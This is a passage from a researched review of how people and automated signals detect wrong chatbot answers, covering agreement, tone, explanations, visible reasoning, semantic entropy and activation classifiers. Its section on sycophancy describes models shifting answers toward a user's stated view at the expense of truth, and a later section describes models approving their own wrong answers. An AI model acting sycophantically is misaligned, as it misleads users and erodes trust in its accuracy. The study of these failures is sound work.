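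Judging by agreement is sensible if the user is right more often than chance and makes different mistakes from the model. The table shows what would happen if a user and a model that is right 80% of the time both answered 100 yes-or-no questions.

| | User right 70% of the time, independent errors | User right 70% of the time, many shared errors | User right 50% of the time, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
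| **Both right** | 56 | 65 | 40 |
| **Only the user right** | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| **Only the model right** | 24 | 15 | 40 |
| **Both wrong** | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| **Model right when they agree** | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| **Model right when they disagree** | 63% | 75% | 80% |
| **AUC of agreement** | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

With independent errors, the user and the model agree on 62 questions, and the model is right on 56 of them, or 90%. They disagree on the other 38, where the model is right on 24, or 63%. Agreement is therefore informative, and a user who accepts matching answers and rejects the rest would have an AUC of 0.70. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, this AUC always equals the user's accuracy, so agreement is uninformative for a user who is guessing.

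Even a well-informed user should check answers that conflict with their own rather than reject them all, because the model is still right in 63% of disagreements. Looking up all 38 conflicting answers would reveal 14 of the model's 20 errors.

Shared errors remove most of this benefit. If the user and the model are both wrong on 15 questions instead of 6, the model is right in 81% of agreements and 75% of disagreements, so agreement barely helps the user tell whether an answer is correct. Checking every answer they disagree on would reveal only 5 of the model's 20 errors. The model would also agree with the user on 80 questions instead of 62, and the user might conclude that it had improved, although its accuracy is the same.

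People and models can easily share errors, such as the outdated belief about chromosome 22, because both learn from the same books and websites. In extreme cases, agreement is evidence that an answer is wrong. One of Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers was designed to agree with about 83% of a participant's wrong choices but only 79% of the right ones, so the adviser's agreement should have made participants less confident. Participants who received no feedback still trusted this adviser more than one who agreed less often but was right far more often.

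The arithmetic may also explain why agreement had little effect on reliance in one experiment. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. For ten hard cases, the researchers chose between two statistical models so that the predictions each person saw matched their own in nine, five or one of the cases. People who had seen more agreement did not consistently rely more on the predictions in later cases, though reliance showed signs of increasing between the lowest and middle levels of agreement when people got no feedback.

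But people were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so they could not learn anything useful about the model from whether it agreed with them on those cases. The researchers had also told everyone that the model was well calibrated, which gave them another reason to trust it. Agreement did make people who received no feedback more confident in their own predictions. On a five-point scale, their confidence was 0.38 points higher at the middle level of agreement than at the lowest, and about another 0.17 points higher at the highest.

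### What happens when an answer contradicts the user

To see how agreement affects people's judgment of a single answer, researchers need to know what those people believed beforehand. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, participants chose the most likely of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI recommendation, which the researchers had scripted to confirm their choice in half the cases and contradict it in the rest.

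Participants changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of cases when the recommendation confirmed it and in 45.7% when the recommendation contradicted it. They were therefore much more likely to accept a recommendation that matched their prior answer, but they did not judge by agreement alone, or they would have rejected nearly every contradicting recommendation. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide after a contradiction, compared with 2.7 seconds after a confirmation. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

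Average confidence rose by 0.96 points after confirmation and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief, but a perfectly rational person could show the same pattern. In the table's example with independent errors, the user starts out 70% likely to be right. Agreement with the model raises this to 90%, but disagreement lowers it only to 63% if the user switches to the model's answer.

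The people who didn't switch are better evidence of bias. They lowered their confidence by only 0.36 points, even though the user in the table who kept their own answer after a disagreement would be 37% likely to be right. But they may have had the best reasons for their diagnosis or trusted AI the least. The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so we can't tell whether people gave up wrong diagnoses more readily than right ones.

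There is some evidence that professionals are also influenced by whether an AI's answer agrees with their own. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw an AI recommendation. Participants rated the recommendation more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When an AI system repeated their mistaken estimates, it reinforced those mistakes.

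### When people expect the model to be right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how well people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. They recorded participants' prior answers to two-option questions with known right answers, and told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants were likely to know much about any of these.

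In the first study, 192 online workers each answered four questions and stated how sure they were. They then questioned GPT-3.5 about each one and answered again. When the researchers had asked the model the four questions directly, it had answered three correctly. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both options. Telling half of all participants about a possible £6 bonus for effective questioning had no significant effect.

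Participants got 55% of the questions right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's own 75%. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%. So they largely gave up their prior answers in favour of the model's, rather than judging the model by what they already believed. But they moved only about half as far towards its wrong answers as towards its right ones, measured in log-odds, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

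The researchers examined 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, the participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from what the model told them, or both.

People who read arguments for both options moved less towards the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, they also did better than the others when the model's answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study did not find that the arguments reliably improved accuracy.

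The second study gave people web access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they gave a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their probabilities. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave final probabilities. Half of the freelancers also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

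The list did not help. People with the list got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse, but the difference disappeared among the other 39, whom the researchers offered $15 for most correct answers. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

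Both groups were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. After their research, they were on average more confident in its answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the belief participants were confirming was that the model is usually right, whereas the agreement hypothesis concerns the user's own prior answer. For example, a participant who first favoured option A, read GPT-4's case for B and then looked for support for B was seeking evidence against their prior answer.

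Biased searching may not be the whole explanation either. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people who verify those may reasonably become surer of its wrong conclusion. Some of the evidence online may also have been misleading. Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers got 73% right on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show whether seeing an answer first makes research less effective.

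Prior knowledge can help people even if they don't assess the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. This strategy helps only while people know the answers to some questions that the model gets wrong.

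### When the model repeats the user's view

A chatbot can also agree with a user because the user has revealed what they think, even at the expense of the truth. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues that found it in all the leading models they examined. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable".

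If a chatbot always repeats the user's view, its agreement is no evidence that the view is right, because it would have agreed either way. Partial repetition also makes agreement much less informative. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time tells the chatbot their answer to each yes-or-no question. The chatbot repeats that answer half of the time and otherwise answers independently with 80% accuracy. They agree on 81 questions in 100, compared with 62 if the chatbot always answered independently. But when they agree, the chatbot is right only 78% of the time, down from 90%. The AUC for using agreement to predict whether the chatbot is right falls from 0.70 to 0.56.

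The chatbot's overall accuracy also falls, from 80% to 75%. Yet a user who judges it by how often it agrees with them would trust it more. When it disagrees with the user, it is still right 63% of the time, but it disagrees only half as often. Users can avoid this problem by asking the question without revealing their view, although that won't remove errors that they and the model have learned from the same sources.

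Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the user's view or kept to a balanced position, and that either complimented the user or stayed neutral in tone. Adapting to the user's view made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but had the opposite effects when the chatbot complimented the user.

This suggests that people become suspicious when a chatbot praises them as well as agreeing with them, but may take the same agreement as sincere when it comes without praise. But compliments also increased trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social partner. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warm chatbot that did not adapt its answers to the user made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Making a chatbot less flattering could make its sycophancy harder to notice if it keeps adapting its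 answers to the user in a neutral tone.

Sun and Wang's participants discussed an opinion, so the experiment can't show whether sycophancy makes people miss more factual errors. The arithmetic implies that it should, at least for people who judge an answer by whether it agrees with what they already believed.

### How much of the judgment is agreement?

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had some ability to tell right from wrong among answers that contradicted their own. They would have had none if they had judged answers only by agreement. We calculate from the study's counts that CORA's answer was right and the physician's prior answer wrong in 171 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 110 of them (64%). When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer only about a third of the time.

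Treating these choices as acceptances and rejections gives an AUC of about 0.64, compared with 0.5 under the strict agreement rule. This excludes decisions in which CORA and the physician were both wrong but disagreed. Some of the difference may come from the physicians' confidence in their own answers rather than from how they read CORA's, because people tend to be more confident when they are right. That would fit Pescetelli and Yeung's confidence model.

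Agreement with their own answers could explain more of the judgments of people who know less. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study mostly expected to get fewer than half of the exam questions right on their own. If someone answers 40% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent of the model's and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will agree with 40% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Judging the model's answers only by that agreement would give an AUC of 0.60, almost exactly what these participants achieved. This may be a coincidence. The researchers did not record what people would have answered before seeing the model's choice, and the AUC would be lower if people tended to make the same errors as the model.

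Overall, the evidence supports a weaker version of the agreement hypothesis. People probably base their trust mainly on agreement when they have a firm view and know nothing about the source's record. Agreement matters less when they know how accurate the source is, as in Lu and Yin's second experiment, or when they doubt their own answer, as most of Recchia and colleagues' participants had reason to. People with no prior answer have to judge the reply by its other features.

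Agreement seems to have its strongest effect on the answers people don't question. Participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study changed a confirmed diagnosis in only 4 of 324 cases. If people accept every answer that matches their own, the user in the table will miss at least 6 of the model's 20 errors when the user's errors are independent of the model's, and at least 15 when the two share many errors, no matter how carefully the user checks answers that contradict their own.

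## Which features of an answer do people go by, and do they signal correctness?

People who have no answer of their own to compare with a chatbot's must judge it by other cues, such as its length or how sure it sounds. A cue can help only if it changes people's confidence and differs between correct and incorrect answers. If a cue raises confidence but is equally common in both, people accept more correct and incorrect answers and get no better at telling them apart.

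For a cue that is either present or absent, we can calculate its value as evidence. Someone who accepts every answer with the cue and rejects the rest would have

AUC = 0.5 + (share of correct answers with the cue − share of incorrect answers with the cue) ÷ 2

A cue found in 80% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones gives an AUC of 0.60. If the cue is equally common in both, at 80%, the AUC is 0.50, however strongly people respond to it.

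Many experiments test only whether a feature changes people's confidence in an answer. Researchers often add the feature equally to correct and incorrect answers, which removes any information about correctness it might carry in ordinary use.

### Length

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the same three models write nine types of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. The long explanations had no word limit and typically ran to 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The short ones had 24 to 34 words, and the shortest were single statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, regardless of the models' actual confidence. GPT-3.5, when told to sound unsure about the two carts that stick together, wrote that the carts might not be moving in the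 same direction.

The 179 participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. But their average AUC, which measures how well their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to the AUC as if it did.

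Both figures are slightly below those from the first experiment, probably because the wording misled people. Expressions of doubt were as common in the models' correct answers as in their incorrect ones. People who saw only a nine-word statement did about as well as people who read a paragraph, so their slight ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones presumably came from their own knowledge.

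*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* suggests that errors might be easiest to catch in medium-length responses. Its 24 participants judged GPT-5's responses to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. They caught about 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. But only seven of the responses were wrong, so each length group had two or three errors, and those in the medium group may have been easier to spot regardless of length.

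### Tone

An assertive tone can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers look for errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by the models of the time. The models were given hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, or no instructions about tone. The researchers then checked some of the texts themselves.

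Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive texts, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. The figures were 4.3% and 20.3% for texts written without instructions about tone, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious texts. So the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors where the researchers found the most, even though they had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group rated texts for overall quality and tended to rate the more assertive ones higher (a correlation of 0.68).

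The crowdworkers' figures combine several people's verdicts, which hides errors that only one of them noticed. Hosking and colleagues also checked only about 60 texts of each kind, so the difference in actual errors between assertive and cautious texts could be due to chance. Even a real difference may have little to do with tone, because the researchers noticed that the cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

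When models choose their own wording, tone does carry a little information, as Sadi and colleagues' comparison of hedged and unhedged answers showed.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of an explanation's tone on 800 people. Each person read one explanation of a model's moral judgment about a situation in a picture, then said whether the explanation contained an error. About 50% reported an error when the explanation used hedges such as "might", compared with 41% when it used words such as "definitely". Tone had no detectable effect on whether people agreed with the judgment.

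Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection. But these percentages appear to include explanations with no planted error, because they average 46%, whereas people flagged about 58% of the flawed explanations. Some of the drop may therefore come from people raising fewer false alarms, which would be a response bias rather than a reduced ability to tell flawed explanations from sound ones. Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot made people readier to accept both right and wrong answers, which seems to be a similar bias.

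### Explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was correct and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

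Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

The main experiment tested 308 people on factual questions with two possible answers. Each person saw eight responses from a fictional system called Theta, half of them wrong. Each response had an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

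When answers had no links, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. These rates imply an AUC of 0.45 without an explanation and 0.48 with one. Both are below 0.5 because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so wrong answers tended to seem more plausible.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses included an explanation but no links, correct answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and wrong answers 5.51. With an explanation, the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question also fell from about two-thirds to 28%, whether the answer was right or wrong.

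The researchers asked ChatGPT to argue for the correct and the incorrect answer in the same way, so the equal ratings partly reflect how well it can argue for either side. A model's explanations of its own mistakes might be less convincing, although Kim and colleagues say ChatGPT's responses to the plain questions were similar.

Links also made people more confident, but they let people check the answer. When answers had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%, bringing the AUC to 0.53. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, they chose the correct answer 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they left the links unopened and about 20% if there were none. People who open links may be more careful in general, but most of the benefit seems to come from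 reading the sources rather than from seeing that there are some.

### Contradictions

If an explanation contradicts itself, something in it must be false, and a reader can often notice the contradiction without knowing the subject. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for correct answers did. One response said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make Brazil's share roughly half.

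People agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and with 70% when it contradicted itself. Rejecting all answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and accepting the rest would have given an AUC of 0.63 on these explanations, well above what the participants achieved. This rule would still have accepted nine of the 12 wrong answers, so the absence of a contradiction is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

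Participants in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* also missed many contradictions between an answer's reasoning and its conclusion. The researchers had planted each error by changing only the conclusion, so readers could have caught it by comparing the two.

A contradiction helps people tell wrong answers from correct ones only if it is more common in wrong answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a 604-person experiment that reused Kim and colleagues' questions but put contradictions in half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. Someone who rejected every answer with a contradiction and accepted the rest would have had an AUC of 0.50 on those responses, no better than chance, because they would have rejected half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones.

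How often wrong answers contain contradictions probably also depends on how accurate the model's supporting facts are. A model may give a wrong answer but state the true figures in its explanation, as ChatGPT did for Brazil. If the figures are wrong too, the explanation can be consistent with the answer.

Other failures of logic can also signal a wrong answer. In *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty*, Madrid, Diehl and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer and justify 541 questions from a German medical licensing exam. They judged the justification logical in all 493 correct answers, but also in 36 of the 48 wrong ones. The lack of a logical justification was therefore a strong sign of error, but most wrong answers had one. The researchers knew which answers were wrong when they judged the justifications, which may have made them stricter with those.

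Checking the facts in these justifications would have revealed few of the errors. Nearly every answer, right or wrong, used both details from the question and outside medical knowledge. Madrid and colleagues attributed only five of the 48 wrong answers to false information. In 30 others, they judged both the facts and the logical link to the answer to be sound. GPT-4's stated confidence averaged 92% for correct answers and 89% for wrong ones, a difference that few readers would notice.

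Readers notice a missing step less often than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park and colleagues' participants flagged 69% of explanations with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 16% of explanations with no planted error. Some participants may have thought the missing steps were too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common flaw the researchers found in ordinary explanations from six models, so readers may encounter them more often than the errors they notice more easily.

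### Clarity and detail

People tend to treat information that is easy to take in as true, according to earlier research summarised in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025). Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Relying on it is reasonable with human writers, since writing a clear and detailed answer usually takes some knowledge. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that this shortcut fails with language models because they can easily produce fluent text whether or not it is true. In its experiment with 81 people, unlabelled fluent false passages got an average rating of 6.28, and unlabelled true ones got 5.78. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that people could tell them apart.

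Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 crowdworkers which of two responses to the same question they trusted more. One response covered the question well using relevant documents. The other covered only one aspect of the question or came from the model's memory, with no sources. People trusted the better response more in only 84 of 300 comparisons, and in the rest they preferred the weaker response or had no preference.

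Participants' comments suggest that they often chose whichever response was clearer or more useful. One participant preferred a response for its "practical, named resources". Specific examples, accurate or not, also increased trust. When the researchers added truthful notes about each response's sources or omissions, people chose the better response in 165 of the 300 comparisons.

This experiment measures trust in poorly supported answers rather than failure to detect errors, because the weaker responses were not necessarily false. People also couldn't see which responses had sources behind them until the notes appeared. Six people supplied 60% of the 300 comparisons, so the sample is narrower than that total suggests. One question asked for the best Marvel film, and good sources matter less for a question like that.

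### Visible reasoning

Many recent models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and some chatbots show users these steps or a summary of them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether seeing the steps or a summary helps people find errors. The participants had finished secondary school and were split into five groups of 25. Each person judged four correct and four incorrect answers by DeepSeek R1 to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The table adds the AUC implied by each pair of rates.

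| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60% | 54% | 0.53 |
| **Explanation arguing for the answer** | 74% | 58% | 0.58 |
| **Summary of the reasoning** | 66% | 51% | 0.58 |
| **Full reasoning** | 75% | 54% | 0.60 |
| **Arguments for and against the answer** | 68% | 47% | 0.60 |

The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so its AUC was as high as the two-sided explanation's. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that visible reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The summaries improved both acceptance rates, though by less than the two-sided explanation, which the paper describes as the only kind that improved both. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so any of these differences in AUC could be due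 to chance.

Whether participants found the reasoning helpful was a poor guide to correctness. They accepted 87% of answers when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and 36% when they said it hadn't. Yet the paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers with reasoning they found helpful were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. Judging answers by this alone would have given an AUC of about 0.55.

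Even a mistake in the reasoning doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school maths examples that contained only valid steps. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers still came with invalid steps. Other models, trained on examples with some of the text scrambled, were nearly as accurate, although none of their reasoning passed the paper's checks. These models were trained for the experiment, so the share of invalid steps in a commercial chatbot's reasoning could be very different.

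Long reasoning is also tiring to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described it as repetitive and badly organised, and struggled to follow it when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. To find errors, some examined the overall plan, while others went straight to the key assumptions or looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. To check a step, they searched the web or compared it with what they already knew.

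### How the cues compare

Readers could improve their judgments by giving more weight to contradictions and less to length, though this would still leave most errors undetected.

| Cue | Effect on people | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Longer explanation** | Raises confidence | None detected |
| **Assertive tone** | People report fewer errors | Slight: a lack of hedging is weak evidence that an answer is correct |
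| **Having an explanation** | Raises agreement with right and wrong answers | Little: people rate explanations of both equally highly |
| **Links to sources** | Raise confidence | Useful mainly when people open them |
| **Contradiction** | Lowers agreement with wrong answers | Strong when present, but most wrong answers have none |
| **Clarity and practical detail** | Raise trust, even in poorly supported answers | Doubtful: models can write clearly about things that are false |
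| **Visible reasoning** | Raises acceptance of correct answers | Uncertain: possibly a small benefit |

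## Do automated signals flag wrong answers better than people do?

Readers can judge an answer only by its text and what they already know. Software can also use the probabilities the model assigned to the words, the model's other answers to the same question, and the values the model computed internally while answering. Researchers turn this information into automated signals, which are scores that flag likely wrong answers without a person reading them.

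### How the signals work

The simplest signal is the probability the model gives its answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is the rescaled probability of the letter it chose. A written answer has several tokens, so a common method is to take the geometric mean of their probabilities. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.71. How well the score works depends on which tokens are included. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, got an AUC of 0.80 when they averaged over the short answer alone, but 0.64 when they included the formatting and the longer explanation.

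Developers can also ask the model about its answer. Steyvers and colleagues did this for trivia answers with a true-or-false check, which uses the model's probability of "true" as the score. Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100, which requires no access to probabilities.

Semantic entropy, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much a model's answers to the same question disagree. The software asks the question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and computes

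semantic entropy = − sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

Suppose a model is asked ten times which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It answers Oasis six times, the Stone Roses three times and James once. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without grouping by meaning, "Oasis" and "It was Oasis" would count as different answers. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.

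Alves and Vermeersch trained a classifier to learn which patterns go with errors, using about 75,000 graded answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The classifier takes the 2,304 numbers, called activations, in the model's final layer after the last token of each answer. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up with a constant, and converts the total to a probability. A total of 0 becomes 0.50 and a total of 1.4 becomes 0.80. Outsiders can't read a commercial model's activations, so the researchers also trained classifiers on only the text of the question, any accompanying passage and the answer.

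Finally, a second model can act as a judge. It is given the question and the answer, and outputs a verdict or a probability that the answer is correct. A judge may have information that the first model lacks, which is an advantage over signals from the model that made the mistake.

### How accurate they are

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. GPT-4, for example, reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

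Alves and Vermeersch compared several signals on one model. The table shows each signal's AUC on new questions from the two datasets used to train the classifiers, and on six datasets not used in training. It also shows what share of answers could skip review based on each signal if 95% of the unreviewed answers had to be correct.

| Signal | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, new datasets | Passed at 95% accuracy, familiar | Passed at 95% accuracy, new |
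|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier on activations** | 0.88 | 0.82 | 62% | 21% |
| **Classifiers on text** | 0.80 | 0.73 | 9–23% | under 1% |
| **Answer probability** | 0.80 | 0.73 | 15% | under 1% |
| **Same model as judge** | 0.72 | 0.69 | under 1% | 0% |
| **Stated confidence** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |

The 0.88 was measured on an easier task than most chatbot questions pose. Of the test answers, 98.5% came from SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The rest came from TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions and come without a passage. The classifier's AUC on TruthfulQA was only 0.62, and the 95% interval was wide (0.53 to 0.70) because there were just 164 questions. The six new datasets also supplied passages, so the study gives little evidence that the classifier works when a model answers from memory.

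Stated confidence performed poorly partly because this small model gave only eight different values across more than 10,000 answers. Larger models do better. Among the 33 models that Cacioli tested on MMLU, the AUC of stated confidence ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The 33 models' average also varied by subject, from 0.750 on applied and professional subjects to 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Difficulty doesn't explain this order, because the models were least accurate on the applied subjects. The pattern for any single model was hardly repeatable. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's subject scores on one half had a typical correlation of only 0.16 with its scores on the other. A developer therefore couldn't use one such test to decide in which subjects to trust a particular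 model's confidence.

How well semantic entropy flags wrong answers also varies by subject. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs for Llama 3.2 3B of 0.88 on trivia, 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on medical questions. For Qwen3 4B, the AUC falls from 0.84 on trivia to 0.65 on medical questions. Results on trivia may therefore overstate how well the method works on medical questions.

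A newer model can have a higher AUC without giving better warnings of its mistakes. Cacioli took questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a stated confidence of at least 70 and checked how its successor handled them. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.5 both had higher AUCs than their predecessors, but only Opus gave better warnings. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors but remained about as confident in the ones it still got wrong. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's, but its average confidence in the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81.

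### What these figures buy

In Yona and colleagues' simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers at an AUC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. For every 100 questions, the user would get 5 wrong answers in either case, along with 36 correct answers and 59 refusals at an AUC of 0.71, or 54 correct answers and 41 refusals at 0.85.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including unanswered ones. Of the answers the user sees, 12% are wrong in the first case and 8% in the second. The score distributions that Yona and colleagues used imply that, at an AUC of 0.71, reducing errors to 5% of the answers shown would require withholding about 97% of the correct answers.

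That last figure depends heavily on how many errors are among the very highest scores, which the AUC barely reflects. Alves and Vermeersch's results show this with real answers. The model was right 81% of the time on the familiar datasets. To make 95% of the passed answers correct, a developer using answer probability (AUC 0.80) would have to hold back about 82% of the correct answers. A developer using the classifier on activations (AUC 0.88) would have to hold back about 27%. The AUCs differ by only 0.08, but the classifier gave top scores to far fewer errors.

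The classifier's advantage shrank on the new datasets, where it could pass only 21% of answers at the same target. Even that figure is a best case, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same answers they tested it on. Part of the decline occurred because the model answered only 65% of these questions correctly.

Developers can send low-scoring answers to a person instead of withholding them. Out of 100 answers from the familiar datasets, the classifier would pass 62, including three wrong ones, and send 38 for review. About 43% of those 38 would be wrong, compared with 19% if the reviewer checked answers at random. The reviewer would not see the three wrong answers that passed.

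### Errors that signals miss

A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. A model that has learned the outdated claim that chromosome 22 is the smallest may repeat it on every attempt, giving a semantic entropy of zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested automated signals with four models on seven benchmarks. Token probabilities helped to flag many repeated errors, so combining them with semantic entropy catches more than using either alone. But both can fail when a model repeats a wrong answer and gives its words high probabilities. The best signal varied by model and dataset.

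Asking a model to check its own work often fails for a similar reason. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, and almost half of all their verdicts were mistaken.

Some of this could simply be leniency, so the researchers also had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

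Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. After five rounds of checking answers and revising them with the verdicts as feedback, at most 6% of the initially wrong answers had become correct. Between 67% and 96%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the model.

A narrower check worked somewhat better. If two possible answers disagree about which lung is affected, for example, the model can check only that detail, without being told which answer it would support. In a first test, this overturned a model's acceptance of 24% of the wrong answers it had accepted and 12% of the correct ones. These results may be worse than a chatbot user would see on text questions, because Jin and colleagues found that models accepted wrong answers much more often on medical images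 than on general ones, and the models tested were far from the strongest available.

Having a different model judge the answers avoids a model's preference for its own errors, but the judge still has to know the subject. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging answers. The judges rejected correct answers more often when the problems were hard. A judge can therefore be least reliable on the questions where a user most needs one, and it may also have learned the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

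### People and signals on the same material

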